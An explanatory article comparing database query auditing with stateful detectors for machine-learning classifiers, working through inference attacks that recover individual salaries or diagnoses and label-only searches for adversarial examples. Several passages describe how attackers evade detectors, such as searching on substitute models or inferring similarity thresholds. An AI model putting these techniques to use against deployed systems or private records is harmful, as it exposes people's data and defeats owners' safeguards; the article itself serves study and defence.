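# Refusing queries on the basis of past queries: database auditing, stateful detectors for machine-learning models, and adaptive probing

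## Refusing a query because of earlier ones

A service that answers questions can refuse a new one because of the query history, which is the record of earlier queries and the answers or refusals they received. Computer scientists have studied this practice since the 1970s for databases of personal records, where someone can combine a few harmless-looking totals to work out one person's salary. Since 2019, security researchers have also tried it on machine-learning models, to stop people who send a model thousands of slightly altered inputs to find one it gets wrong.

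### Two totals and one salary

Kenthapadi's *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* describes a statistical database as a table with one row per person and one column per attribute, such as age, gender or medical history. Medical researchers want to learn from it how heart disease varies with age, and they don't need names to do so. The curator, who holds the data and decides which questions to answer, therefore lets them ask only for aggregates: counts, sums or averages over a group of records.

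Statistics about overlapping groups can reveal information about one person. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, imagine an electrical engineering department with a single female professor. Suppose the department pays its ten professors a total of $940,000 a year, and the nine men among them $851,000. Each total is an ordinary statistic about a group, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the woman earns $89,000.

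The same trick works on counts. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call it a differencing attack. An attacker asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The two counts differ by one if X has the trait and by zero if he doesn't. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* that encrypting the data would not help, because the leak comes from correct answers to permitted questions.

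An obvious fix is to refuse questions about small groups. The curator refuses any statistic over fewer than *k* records, for some chosen *k*. In a database of *N* records, he also refuses any statistic over more than *N* − *k*, since subtracting it from the statistic for the whole database would reveal the statistic for a small group. With *k* = 2, this rule blocks the total for the nine men if the database holds only those ten professors. If the database holds the whole university, the curator answers the queries for both the nine men and all ten professors.

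The repair almost never works. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that a questioner can nearly always get statistics on a small group by padding it with other people and then subtracting the padding. Denning and Schlörer give an example with a table of 165 people, in which exactly one person has a certain combination of two attributes. A query counting that person together with seven others returns 8, and a query counting only the seven others returns 7. With *k* = 5, neither query looks suspicious, but subtracting the salary totals for the same two groups gives the person's salary.

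Denning and Schlörer call rules of this kind memoryless because they judge each question without any record of earlier ones. But the combination of answers reveals the salary. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) concluded that the decision to answer must depend on what the user has already learned, and they gave an example in which checking for suspicious pairs of questions would not be enough.

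Their database records gifts from nine political contributors, and the curator releases only twelve totals, each covering three contributors who share an attribute such as industry or region. Let *c* be the first contributor's gift in thousands of dollars. The sugar industry gave 120 in total and the Northeast gave 90. These groups have two members in common. The remaining member is the sixth contributor for sugar and the first for the Northeast, so the sixth gave *c* + 30. The other totals similarly give every gift in terms of *c*. The three southerners gave 330 − 5*c*, 240 − 2*c* and 480 − 2*c*. Their published total is 510, so 1,050 − 9*c* = 510, and *c* = 60. The first contributor therefore gave $60,000, and the other eight gifts can be calculated from that.

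### Checking before or after the answer

Dwork calls the remedy query auditing. The curator evaluates each query in light of earlier ones and refuses it if the answer would disclose protected data. Denning and Schlörer credit the idea to Fellegi but add that he did not propose a practical way of doing it.

An auditor can do this work at two different moments, and Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, set out the difference. Offline auditing takes a finished collection of queries and answers and checks whether anything forbidden came out. Online auditing takes the queries one at a time and decides, before each answer, whether that answer would disclose something when combined with the earlier ones. (Dwork and Roth use the same two words for another distinction, between publishing a dataset once and answering questions as they arrive.)

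In the professor's case, an offline auditor finds both totals in the log and reports that her salary has been disclosed. The curator learns who asked and can act on it, but this doesn't help the professor. An online auditor answers the query about the whole department and then refuses the one about the men.

If the questions had arrived in the other order, the online auditor would have released the men's total and refused the department's. Neither total is dangerous on its own, so which one a researcher can get depends on what was asked before. The auditor also has to decide whether to answer each query without knowing what comes next, while the questioner may be adaptive, choosing each query in light of all earlier answers and refusals. A curator who answers freely at the start may later have to refuse questions that are far more useful.

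### Searching for an input that a model gets wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "dog" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Companies often run classifiers on their own servers and let customers see only the output, not the model's parameters (the numbers set by training). *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the examples of Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision, which return a label for an image that a user sends.

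Neural network classifiers are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. For a photograph *x* that the model *f* labels correctly, an adversarial example is an altered photograph *x′* within a small distance ε of *x* for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). If ε is small enough, a person still sees the same object in *x′*.

Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate such an input. The gradient of the model's error shows the direction in which to change each pixel slightly so that the error grows, and the attacker changes the pixels accordingly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the results, so he has to estimate the gradient from those results. This is easier when the service returns a confidence score with each label, as some do, because a slight change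 to the input shifts the score a little but usually leaves the label the same.

A label-only search produces an unusual trail of queries because the label typically changes only when the input crosses or comes near the model's decision boundary, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. This boundary is the border between inputs labelled "dog" and inputs with other labels. The attacker learns almost nothing from queries far from it.

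The family of attacks they study works like this:

1. Pick a direction in which to alter the original image, and find how far one must go before the label changes. The attacker does this by repeated halving: try the midpoint, see on which side of the border it falls, and halve again. Ten halvings narrow the distance to about a thousandth of the starting interval, and the last few images are practically identical.
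2. Turn the direction very slightly, keep the distance the same, and ask for the label. If the model still gets the image wrong, the border is closer in the new direction. Each such test costs one query.
3. Repeat the test for many slight turns, combine the results into an estimate of the best way to turn, take a step, and measure the distance again.

The images in their experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, consist of up to 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers each, so an attacker can alter an image in a great many directions. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The label-only results of Xu and colleagues suggest that attacks need more queries when the alteration has to stay small. Against CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, their best method succeeded on 48.7% of images within 2,000 queries and on 78.8% within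 10,000.

Chen and colleagues realized that a defender could use this trail. Each step of a search is small, and estimating the gradient takes a cluster of samples around the current image, so successive queries are suspiciously similar even when each one looks normal on its own. Their stateful detector stores past inputs and acts when too many of them are close to a new one. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) extends this approach by combining the similarity of the inputs with the pattern of the model's answers over time.

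An attacker can avoid sending the target a revealing series of queries by searching on a different model. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another trained for the same task. The attacker can therefore train a substitute, attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, and send only the result to the real target. Chen and colleagues say that their detector can't catch this, and they propose pairing it with another type of defence. Substitutes also make an ordinary search more efficient. The 78.8% that Xu and colleagues report came from a method that used hints from two substitute models; their version without hints reached 30.7% with the same query limit. So the number of queries that reach a detector depends a good deal on the substitutes the attacker already has.

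### The two rules side by side

The detector column below follows the scheme of Chen and colleagues. Later designs differ in what they store and how they respond.

| | Online auditor of a database | Stateful detector for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | The values in individual records | The model, against a search for adversarial examples |
| Stores | Past queries and their answers | Each account's recent inputs, in compressed form |
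| Refuses when | The answer, combined with earlier ones, would disclose a record | The new input lies too close to several stored ones |
| Questioner sees | The true answer, or a refusal | A label, or the loss of the account, at once or after a random delay |

The row on when each rule refuses does not show a large difference between them. An online auditor tests for the harm itself. Whether two totals determine a salary is a matter of arithmetic, which the auditor can do before the questioner does. A detector tests only for a sign of an attack, such as a series of similar inputs. It can therefore flag someone who innocently uploads six nearly identical holiday photographs of the same dog, and miss an attacker who finds a way to search with dissimilar inputs.

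The secrets also differ. The curator must never release a salary, but the model's owner is in business to provide labels, and no single label does any damage.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Security research assumes that the questioner knows how the auditor or the detector decides. Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers in 1883, required that a system stay secure even after it falls into enemy hands. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender may keep a key secret, because he can quickly replace a stolen one, but he must not rely on keeping the method secret. Methods leak through publications and former employees, and a patient outsider can often work one out by experiment.

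The history of defences for machine-learning models strongly supports the principle. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them only against weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them. It cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that bypassed thirteen defences. It asks for tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the particular defence in mind. Chen and colleagues did test their detector against attackers who knew how it worked.

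Curators of official statistics have not always gone so far. Denning and Schlörer describe a US Census Bureau rule for economic data that treats a total as sensitive if *n* or fewer respondents make up more than *k* per cent of it, and they note that the values of *n* and *k* are usually kept secret. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle if the two numbers are treated as the key, but that key is very small. A detector's similarity threshold, the distance below which it treats two inputs as suspiciously alike, is a single number, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes attacks that begin by inferring such properties from the defence's responses.

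A questioner who knows the rule for refusing queries can learn from a refusal by working out what must be true for the rule to have applied. In a database, the refusal may depend on the very records the auditor is protecting, a possibility that *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addresses. With a machine-learning model, the refusal depends on the stored inputs and the threshold, which an attacker needs to know to keep his next query from being detected. For both databases and models, the question is when a refusal based on past queries protects what it is supposed to protect, and when it informs the attacker instead.

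## What counts as disclosure and how an auditor checks for it

An auditor needs an exact test for disclosure to refuse the right queries. The oldest test is for full disclosure, which occurs when the answers leave only one possible value for somebody's record. Dobkin and colleagues define this by comparing the true database, with values *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, with every other database that would have produced the same answers. If some *d*ᵢ that the questioner didn't already know is the same in all of them, the answers have disclosed it. The professor's salary meets this test because every payroll that fits both totals has $89,000 in her row.

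The test for full disclosure can miss cases where most people would think the data had been given away. Suppose a school releases totals of exam marks, which everyone knows run from 0 to 100 with fractions allowed, and the total for two pupils is 199.8. Neither can have more than 100, so each has at least 99.8. This isn't full disclosure, because infinitely many pairs of marks still fit the total.

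If two pupils' marks out of 100 total 200, both marks must be 100, which is full disclosure. Every group has a total like this, such as 3,000 for thirty pupils. So an auditor that refuses any query for which *some* possible answer would disclose a mark has to refuse every sum from the start. Shmatikov makes the same point about yes/no data, where a count equal to the size of the group reveals that everyone in it is a "yes". He suggests that the auditor consider the actual values. The school could then release a total of 117 and refuse one of 200, although the refusal itself would reveal some information.

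Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that a value can be any real number, with no known limits, an assumption that fits salaries and marks poorly.

### Measuring a change in probability

A weaker notion, partial disclosure, covers cases like the total of 199.8. Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, give the example of a researcher who knows that Mr. X is the only 42-year-old man from a certain company in a hospital's records. The researcher asks how many such men have schizophrenia, and the answer is 0. He now knows that Mr. X doesn't have schizophrenia, though not what he does have. For numbers, they say partial disclosure occurs once a questioner can estimate a value with a variance below a limit the curator sets.

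A fixed limit takes no account of what the questioner knew at the start. If everyone at a firm earns between $50,000 and $51,000, an outsider who knows this can estimate any salary closely without asking anything. Kenthapadi and colleagues instead compare probabilities before and after the answers. They assume that the records come from a probability distribution that the attacker also knows, and they cut the range of values into equal intervals. For every record *x*ᵢ and every interval *I*, they require

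1 − λ ≤ Pr(*x*ᵢ ∈ *I* | answers so far) / Pr(*x*ᵢ ∈ *I*) ≤ 1/(1 − λ).

The curator picks λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ is stricter. Partial disclosure occurs when the ratio leaves this band for at least one record and interval.

Suppose λ = 0.2 and each pupil's mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the others. With ten equal intervals, a mark initially has a 10% chance of falling in each, and that probability must stay between 8% and 12.5%. If the total for two pupils is 98, each mark is now equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 98. The probability of a mark above 90 falls to 8/98, or 8.2%, which is within the limits. With a total of 97, it falls to 7/97, or 7.2%, which is too low. Only totals between about 97.8 and 102.2 pass, and the chance of getting one is roughly 4%. The auditor should therefore refuse totals for pairs of pupils. In a large class,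 one mark has little effect on the total, so the total usually reveals little about any one mark.

This definition also misses some disclosures. If an answer reveals that two marks add up to exactly 100, each mark is still as likely as before to be anywhere in the range, so every ratio is 1. But anyone who later learns one mark can get the other by subtraction. The ratios also depend on the assumed distribution. A teacher who knows that one of the pupils is excellent starts from different probabilities, so an answer that passes the auditor's test may still tell that teacher a lot.

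Kenthapadi and colleagues build their guarantee on a game between an attacker and the auditor. A database is drawn from the distribution, and then there are up to *T* rounds:

1. The attacker chooses a query in light of all earlier answers and refusals.
2. The auditor gives the true answer or refuses.
3. The attacker wins if the ratio for any record and any interval is now outside the band.

The auditor meets the definition if no attacker can win with probability above δ. This probability accounts for the random draw of the database and any random choices the attacker or the auditor makes.

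The allowance δ lets the auditor answer sum queries again. Thirty pupils could score nearly 3,000 in total, and releasing that total would disclose a great deal. But such a total is so unlikely that the auditor can accept the risk and answer the query. With δ = 0, it would have to refuse. The guarantee covers only the first *T* queries.

### Rules that look only at the groups

The earliest online auditors were simpler and ignored both the data and the answers. A minimum group size is not enough by itself, because a questioner can add other records to a small group and then subtract their contribution. Such attacks use groups that share nearly all their members, so Dobkin and colleagues also studied a limit on overlap. Every query must cover at least *k* records, and no two queries may share more than *r* records. They also assume that the questioner already knows ℓ of the values.

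They prove that disclosure then takes at least 1 + (*k* − (ℓ + 1))/*r* queries. Kenthapadi and colleagues give a stronger bound, (2*k* − (ℓ + 1))/*r*, which they credit to Dobkin and colleagues and to Reiss's *Security in databases* (1979).

The stronger bound follows from how a questioner isolates one value. He adds some totals and subtracts others, perhaps with multipliers, until every record cancels except his target and the ℓ values he knows. Suppose he adds the total of group *A* and subtracts the total of group *B*. A member of *A* can cancel only if it also belongs to a subtracted group, and each subtracted group contains at most *r* members of *A*. Likewise, members of *B* can cancel only against added groups. At most ℓ + 1 records are exempt from cancelling, and none of them can be exempt in both *A* and *B*, because a record in both groups is already both added and subtracted. That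 leaves at least 2*k* − (ℓ + 1) memberships to match, and each query can match at most *r* of them.

With *k* = 100, *r* = 1 and ℓ = 1, the bound is (200 − 2)/1 = 198 queries. The weaker bound gives only 99. Dobkin and colleagues also describe an attack that needs exactly 198, so no better bound is possible for these settings. A version with *k* = 3 shows how it works. The questioner knows *a*, wants *t*, and uses four other records, *p*, *q*, *u* and *v*. He asks for four totals:

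- *a* + *p* + *q*
- *a* + *u* + *v*
- *t* + *p* + *u*
- *t* + *q* + *v*

The four records other than *a* and *t* form a square with rows *pq* and *uv*. The attacker asks for the total of each row together with *a* and of each column together with *t*. No two of these groups share more than one record. The two row totals minus the two column totals equal 2*a* − 2*t*, and since he knows *a*, this gives him *t*. For *k* = 100, the square has 99 rows and 99 columns, so the attack needs a database of at least 99² + 2 = 9,803 records.

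Under these limits, an auditor can therefore answer 197 queries but must refuse everything afterwards, because a program can quickly send 198. Adam and Wortmann, who use the weaker bound, say that for typical settings the number of queries needed is no practical obstacle to an attacker.

With a smaller database, the auditor has to refuse all new queries much sooner. Suppose the database has 1,000 records and the same limits apply. The first query covers at least 100 records. The second can reuse only one of them, so it needs at least 99 new ones, the third needs at least 98, and so on. Ten queries use up at least 955 records, which leaves no more than 45, and an eleventh would need at least 90 new ones. The auditor can therefore answer at most ten different queries. Dobkin and colleagues use this kind of counting to show that with fewer than 5,049 records, no permitted sequence of queries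 isolates a value at these settings. The rule is safe in a small database mainly because it allows so few queries.

Even in a large database, the overlap limit blocks some of the most useful comparisons. Adam and Wortmann point out that the curator can't release statistics both for all patients and for those who received a certain treatment, because the second group is part of the first.

The proof also requires that values have no known limits, but Dobkin and colleagues define the values in a database as natural numbers, which have a minimum. If a hundred gifts add up to the smallest possible total, each must be the minimum, so a single permitted query discloses all of them.

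Medians can also disclose individual values. The same paper shows that someone who can ask for the median of any *k* records, where *k* is odd and the values are all different, can determine a value with at most 3(*k* + 1)/2 + 2 queries. For *k* = 99, that is at most 152 queries over only 101 records. The attack requires no prior knowledge, but the groups it queries overlap almost completely.

### Solving the equations for sums

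An auditor can permit far more queries if it works out what the answered sums imply together. Adam and Wortmann describe Audit Expert, a method that Chin and Özsoyoğlu published in 1982. It treats each answered sum as a linear equation and keeps a matrix with one column per record and one row per independent equation. For each new query, it adds a row with a 1 for each record in the group and a 0 for every other, then combines rows by elimination. If this produces a row with a single nonzero entry, the answer would disclose that record's value, and the auditor refuses.

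Adam and Wortmann give an example with five records and four totals: *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₃ + *x*₄, *x*₁ + *x*₃ + *x*₅ and *x*₂ + *x*₄ + *x*₅. No two totals share more than one record, and no three of them together reveal any record's value. But adding the last two and subtracting the first two gives 2*x*₅, which reveals *x*₅. Audit Expert therefore answers whichever three come first and refuses the fourth. It needs to know only which records each total includes, not their values.

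For full disclosure, this test is exact as long as values can be any real number, and it can allow many queries. If 1,000 employees are split into two halves and every query covers equally many people from each, then raising every salary in one half by a dollar and lowering every salary in the other by a dollar would leave all the totals unchanged. No salary can be determined, so the auditor can answer every such query, while the overlap rule stops after ten. But after enough of these totals, the only thing the questioner doesn't know is the size of that shift, so if he finds out one colleague's salary, he can calculate the other 999. Audit Expert offers no protection against partial disclosure, and Adam and Wortmann rate its resistance to outside knowledge as very low. In its favour, they note that the questioner has to know exactly who is in each group, which they think is rare in practice.

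The work per query grows with the square of the number of records, from around a million steps for 1,000 records to a trillion for a million, so Adam and Wortmann consider the method suitable only for small databases. If the records have a fixed order and every query covers an unbroken stretch of them, a later version needs a number of steps proportional to the number of records, provided it has answered fewer queries than there are records. Even so, *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists the burden of tracking past queries and collusion between users as the two main problems with query restriction.

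Like any online auditor, Audit Expert may have to refuse useful queries because of what it answered earlier. Chin and Özsoyoğlu showed that releasing as much harmless information as possible is an NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size.

Adam and Wortmann describe one other variant, proposed by McLeish in 1983, that resembles a stateful detector more than an auditor. Each record has a key of *k* bits, and a query fixes some bits and leaves the rest open. McLeish calculated that a query reveals the least information on average when the share of open bits is (1/*k*)^(1/(*k*−1)), or about 84% for a 17-bit key, and argued that queries close to this share are the riskiest. The curator watches for users whose queries come suspiciously close to this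 share.

### Maxima and extreme elements

When the curator reports the largest value in a group, the answers aren't linear equations, so the auditor needs another test. Shmatikov takes one from Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan's *Auditing Boolean attributes* (2003). Each answer puts an upper bound on the value of everyone in the group, and the auditor keeps the lowest bound for each person. A query's extreme elements are the members of its group whose lowest bound equals the answer. They are the only members who could have that value, so if there is just one, that person must have it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved the converse, that a set of maxima determines someone's value only if that person is the sole extreme element of some query.

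Suppose the highest bonus among Ana and Ben is 9, in thousands of dollars, and the highest among Ana and Carl is 4. The lowest upper bounds are then 4 for Ana, 9 for Ben and 4 for Carl. Ana can't have received 9, so Ben did. The second query has two extreme elements, because either Ana or Carl could have received the 4, so it doesn't determine either bonus. An online auditor would still refuse the second query, because answering it would reveal Ben's bonus even though the query doesn't include him.

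If the second answer had been 12 instead, Ana's bound would still be 9, so Carl must have received 12. If it had been 9, both queries would have two extreme elements and no one's bonus would be determined. So the second query is safe only when its answer is also 9. With sums, the auditor could decide from the groups alone, but here the decision depends on the bonuses themselves.

The check is fast because the auditor goes through the queries only twice, once to find the bounds and once to count the extreme elements. But the check detects only full disclosure. From the first answer alone, Ben's colleagues can learn that he or Ana received exactly 9 and that neither received more. If bonuses can reach 20, the probability of every interval above 9 drops to zero for both of them, which is partial disclosure for any λ.

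### What an auditor can compute

An auditor can check sums alone or maxima alone in polynomial time, provided the values are unbounded real numbers. Checking a mixture of the two is much harder. If a group's maximum is known, at least one member has that value and nobody has more. To combine this with equations for sums, the auditor may have to consider every member who could hold each maximum, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Kenthapadi and colleagues cite Francis Chin's proof that auditing a mixture of sums and maxima is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

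Sums are also hard to audit when the data can take only a few values. Shmatikov gives three equations over yes/no data, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *x* + *y* + *w* = 1
- *y* + *z* = 1
- *x* + *z* = 1

The last two make *x* and *y* equal, so the first becomes 2*x* + *w* = 1. Over the real numbers this has infinitely many solutions, and Audit Expert would report no disclosure. But if *x* and *w* must each be 0 or 1, then *x* = 0 and *w* = 1, and the other two values follow.

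Kleinberg and colleagues proved that auditing sums over such data is coNP-complete. Two databases that give the same answers but differ in a value prove that the value is still hidden, and anyone can check them quickly. Proving that a value has been disclosed requires ruling out every such pair, and there may be no short way to do that.

Jonsson and Krokhin's *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (2008) gives a short proof based on an NP-complete puzzle. The puzzle lists many groups of three people and asks whether everyone can be labelled yes or no so that each group contains exactly one yes. The proof relies partly on sets of answers that no database could produce, but a small change makes it work with truthful answers. Suppose the same patient, *v*, is added to every group, and *v* has a disease that nobody else has. Counting the people with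 the disease in any group then gives 1. Given these answers, *v* could be healthy only if exactly one of the other three people in each group had the disease, which would be a solution to the puzzle. So an auditor that could always tell quickly whether the answers disclose *v*'s diagnosis could also solve the puzzle quickly.

Jonsson and Krokhin also consider testing whether the answers narrow a value down to *K* possibilities or fewer, a condition between full and partial disclosure. This can be harder than testing for full disclosure. With some types of query on data that has three possible values, an auditor can quickly tell whether a value is fully disclosed, but deciding whether it has been narrowed down to two possibilities or fewer is coNP-complete.

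These results concern the worst case. A particular query history may be easy to check, but a curator can't rely on this when an attacker chooses the queries. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) cites the need to avoid auditing as one of the motivations for differential privacy, which adds noise to the answers.

For yes/no data, Kleinberg and colleagues offer an approximate auditor that answers a query only when a simple test confirms that doing so is safe. For each person, the auditor lists the queries that include them. If everyone can be matched with someone who has the same list and the opposite value, no value is disclosed. Swapping the values of any matched pair would leave every answer unchanged, so the questioner can't tell which of the two has the yes.

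The test is conservative, so the auditor sometimes refuses harmless queries. Suppose that *a* + *b* = 1 and *b* + *c* = 1. The values could be 1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 0, so the answers don't determine anyone's value. But the auditor still refuses, because *a* appears only in the first query, *c* only in the second and *b* in both, so no two people have the same list of queries.

The test also becomes stricter as queries accumulate. Each new query can split a set of people with identical lists into those it includes and those it leaves out, and each part must still contain both a yes and a no. Ten queries can create up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, which would require at least 2,048 people, with one yes and one no in each set. For a rare disease, the auditor may have to start refusing after very few queries. When it starts depends on who is ill, because the test uses the actual diagnoses.

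## How a refusal can reveal the protected data

An auditor that uses the actual records to decide whether to answer can reveal information about them by refusing. The approximate auditor for yes/no data has this flaw. Suppose the questioner first asks how many of two particular people have a disease, and the rest of the database includes both sick and healthy people. The auditor answers only if exactly one of the two is sick, so if it refuses, the questioner learns that either both have the disease or neither does.

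Kenthapadi and colleagues found in 2005 that the same thing can happen whenever a curator builds an online auditor out of an offline one. The obvious way to do this has three steps:

1. When a query arrives, compute the true answer.
2. Add it to the log of earlier answers and run the offline check on the whole log.
3. If the check finds no disclosure, release the answer. Otherwise refuse, and take the query out of the log again.

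A refusal rule is sound if no sequence of queries it permits can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The rule above can be unsound even if the offline check never makes a mistake, because the check was designed for finished logs in which every query was answered and does not account for what a refusal reveals. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), the journal version of the work, describes this problem. According to Kenthapadi (2006), earlier work had overlooked it, and an attacker could use some of the auditors proposed there to learn the data of a large fraction of the people in a database.

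### Three bonuses that add up to 15

Shmatikov presents an example by Nissim in which one refusal discloses three values. The values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are three colleagues' bonuses in thousands of dollars, and can be any real numbers. The auditor has to prevent full disclosure. The questioner asks for the sum, and the auditor answers 15, which doesn't determine any of the bonuses. The questioner then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses.

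The questioner can work out why the auditor refused. The bonuses average 5, so the largest is at least 5. If it were more than 5, say 9, any of the three people could have it, so the auditor could have answered without disclosing anyone's bonus. If the largest is exactly 5, the other two must also be 5, because otherwise the sum would be less than 15. The auditor refuses only in this case, so the refusal reveals that all three bonuses are 5.

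The questioner would have learned the same thing from an answer of 5, so the refusal protected nobody. Shmatikov compares the database auditor to witnesses who decline to answer questions on constitutional grounds. One of his two examples is David Duncan, a former auditor for Enron.

Three equal values are a coincidence, though not a very unusual one among people on the same pay scale. An attacker can do much better by asking only for maxima.

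### Maxima over groups of four

Kenthapadi and colleagues describe an attack that recovers an eighth of the data on average, provided that all the values are different. The auditor uses the exact test for maxima, which looks for a query with only one extreme element. The attacker splits the database into separate groups of four and treats each group as follows:

1. Ask for the maximum of all four. The auditor answers, say, 9, because any of the four could have that value.
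2. Drop one person at random and ask for the maximum of the other three. If the dropped person has the 9, the true answer is lower. Releasing it would show that none of the other three has the 9, so the auditor refuses. If someone else has the 9, the answer is 9 again, which discloses nothing, and the auditor gives it.
3. If the auditor answered, drop a second person at random and ask for the maximum of the remaining two. Again, the auditor refuses only if the person just dropped has the 9.

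The attacker can therefore infer from a refusal at either step whose value is 9. The first person dropped has it with probability 1/4. If the first does not, the second has it with probability 1/3, which adds 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. On average, the attacker learns one value from half of the groups, or one value for every eight records. He has to stop when two people are left, because the auditor would refuse a query about a single person whatever the value was.

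This procedure reveals the most values per record when the attacker uses groups of four. With groups of *m*, he can drop *m* − 2 people before he has to stop, so he finds the maximum with probability (*m* − 2)/*m*. He therefore learns (*m* − 2)/*m*² values per record, which is 1/9 for groups of three, 1/8 for groups of four, 3/25 for groups of five, and steadily less for larger groups.

Although the auditor releases only answers that pass its test, an attacker in a company with 1,000 employees can expect to learn 125 salaries with at most 750 queries. Each is the highest in its group, and he has a 50% chance of learning the highest salary in the company.

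### Comparing neighbours in yes/no data

With yes/no data, refusals can reveal the whole database. Suppose seven people have the values 1111000, where 1 means yes, and the auditor refuses any sum that would determine someone's value. The attacker asks for the sum of each pair of adjacent values.

| Query | True answer | Response | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 | Refusal | *x*₁ = *x*₂ |
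| *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 2 | Refusal | *x*₂ = *x*₃ |
| *x*₃ + *x*₄ | 2 | Refusal | *x*₃ = *x*₄ |
| *x*₄ + *x*₅ | 1 | 1 | *x*₄ ≠ *x*₅ |
| *x*₅ + *x*₆ | 0 | Refusal | *x*₅ = *x*₆ |
| *x*₆ + *x*₇ | 0 | Refusal | *x*₆ = *x*₇ |

A sum of 0 or 2 would disclose both values, so the auditor refuses whenever two neighbours are equal. A sum of 1 doesn't show which of the two values is 1, so the auditor answers whenever they differ. If it answers only for the fourth and fifth of seven values and refuses for every other pair of neighbours, the database must be 1111000 or 0000111.

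The attacker then asks for *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₆, which is 2 for the first database and 1 for the second. The auditor allows the query because the only earlier answer in its log, *x*₄ + *x*₅ = 1, involves none of these three people. The answer is 2, so the attacker now knows all seven values. The two answers in the auditor's log still allow 24 databases: two ways to fill *x*₄ and *x*₅, three ways for *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₆ to add up to 2, and four ways to fill *x*₁ and *x*₇.

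The last query can't include both *x*₄ and *x*₅. The auditor has a record that they add up to 1, so the answer would determine the third value and the auditor would refuse. A suitable query exists whenever the pairs have produced at least one answer and at least two refusals. If ten people's values were decided by coin flips, there would be a suitable query about 98% of the time. If everyone has the same value, the auditor refuses every pair, and the attacker learns that the database is all yes or all no but can't tell which.

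A similar attack works on large groups, so a curator can't prevent this kind of leak just by refusing sums over small ones. Suppose a query over fifty people returns 20. The attacker repeats it with one member, Ann, replaced by an outsider, Bob. If Ann and Bob have different values, the new total is 19 or 21, which would disclose both values, so the auditor refuses. If they have the same value, the total is 20 again and the auditor answers. The attacker can compare Ann with every outsider in this way, using one query for each. A limit on overlap would prevent this, because the two groups share 49 members.

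### A refusal followed by an answer

Sometimes a refusal is harmless until a later answer completes it. In another of Nissim's examples that Shmatikov presents, three values *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop anyone from narrowing a value down to an interval of length 1. (The slides give the limit as ±1, but their figures fit an interval of length 1.)

The questioner asks for *d*₁ + *d*₂, and the auditor refuses. Most sums would leave a wide range of possibilities for each value. For example, if the sum were 60, each value could be anything from 0 to 60. The auditor would refuse only if the sum were at most 1 or at least 199, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ must both lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 99 and 100.

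He then asks for *d*₂ + *d*₃, which is 50. The auditor has released nothing so far, and the sum alone would allow each of these two values to be anywhere from 0 to 50, so the auditor answers. But now *d*₂ can't be 99 or more, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ must both lie between 0 and 1, and *d*₃ between 49 and 50. The questioner has narrowed all three values to intervals of the forbidden length, including *d*₁, which doesn't appear in any query the auditor answered.

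If the values were independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, only about one pair in 10,000 would have such an extreme sum. This attack is therefore much less practical than the one on maxima.

### What the auditor fails to count

All four attacks exploit the same error. Let *C* be the set of databases that fit the answers so far, and let *D* be the subset of *C* for which the true answer to the next query would disclose something. When the auditor refuses that query, a questioner who knows the rule can discard every database outside *D*, but the auditor judges the following query as if all of *C* were still possible. In the yes/no example, the first refusal reduced the number of possible databases from 128 to 64, but the auditor still counted 128. In the bonus example, *C* was infinite and *D* contained a single set of values.

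The error can also occur with queries other than sums and maxima. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, study databases that answer yes/no questions about facts, protected by a program they call a censor. In one example, the censor must hide that a job applicant has cancer but may disclose that an applicant doesn't. The natural rule is to answer "no" for applicants without cancer and refuse to answer for those with it, but then every refusal reveals that the applicant has cancer. To prevent this, the censor must also refuse for applicants without cancer.

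Some databases are incomplete, so a query can also return "don't know". Biskup and Weibert point out that even a partial conclusion from a refusal can be harmful, such as learning that the database holds a definite answer. In some cases, the censor can't safely return "don't know" either.

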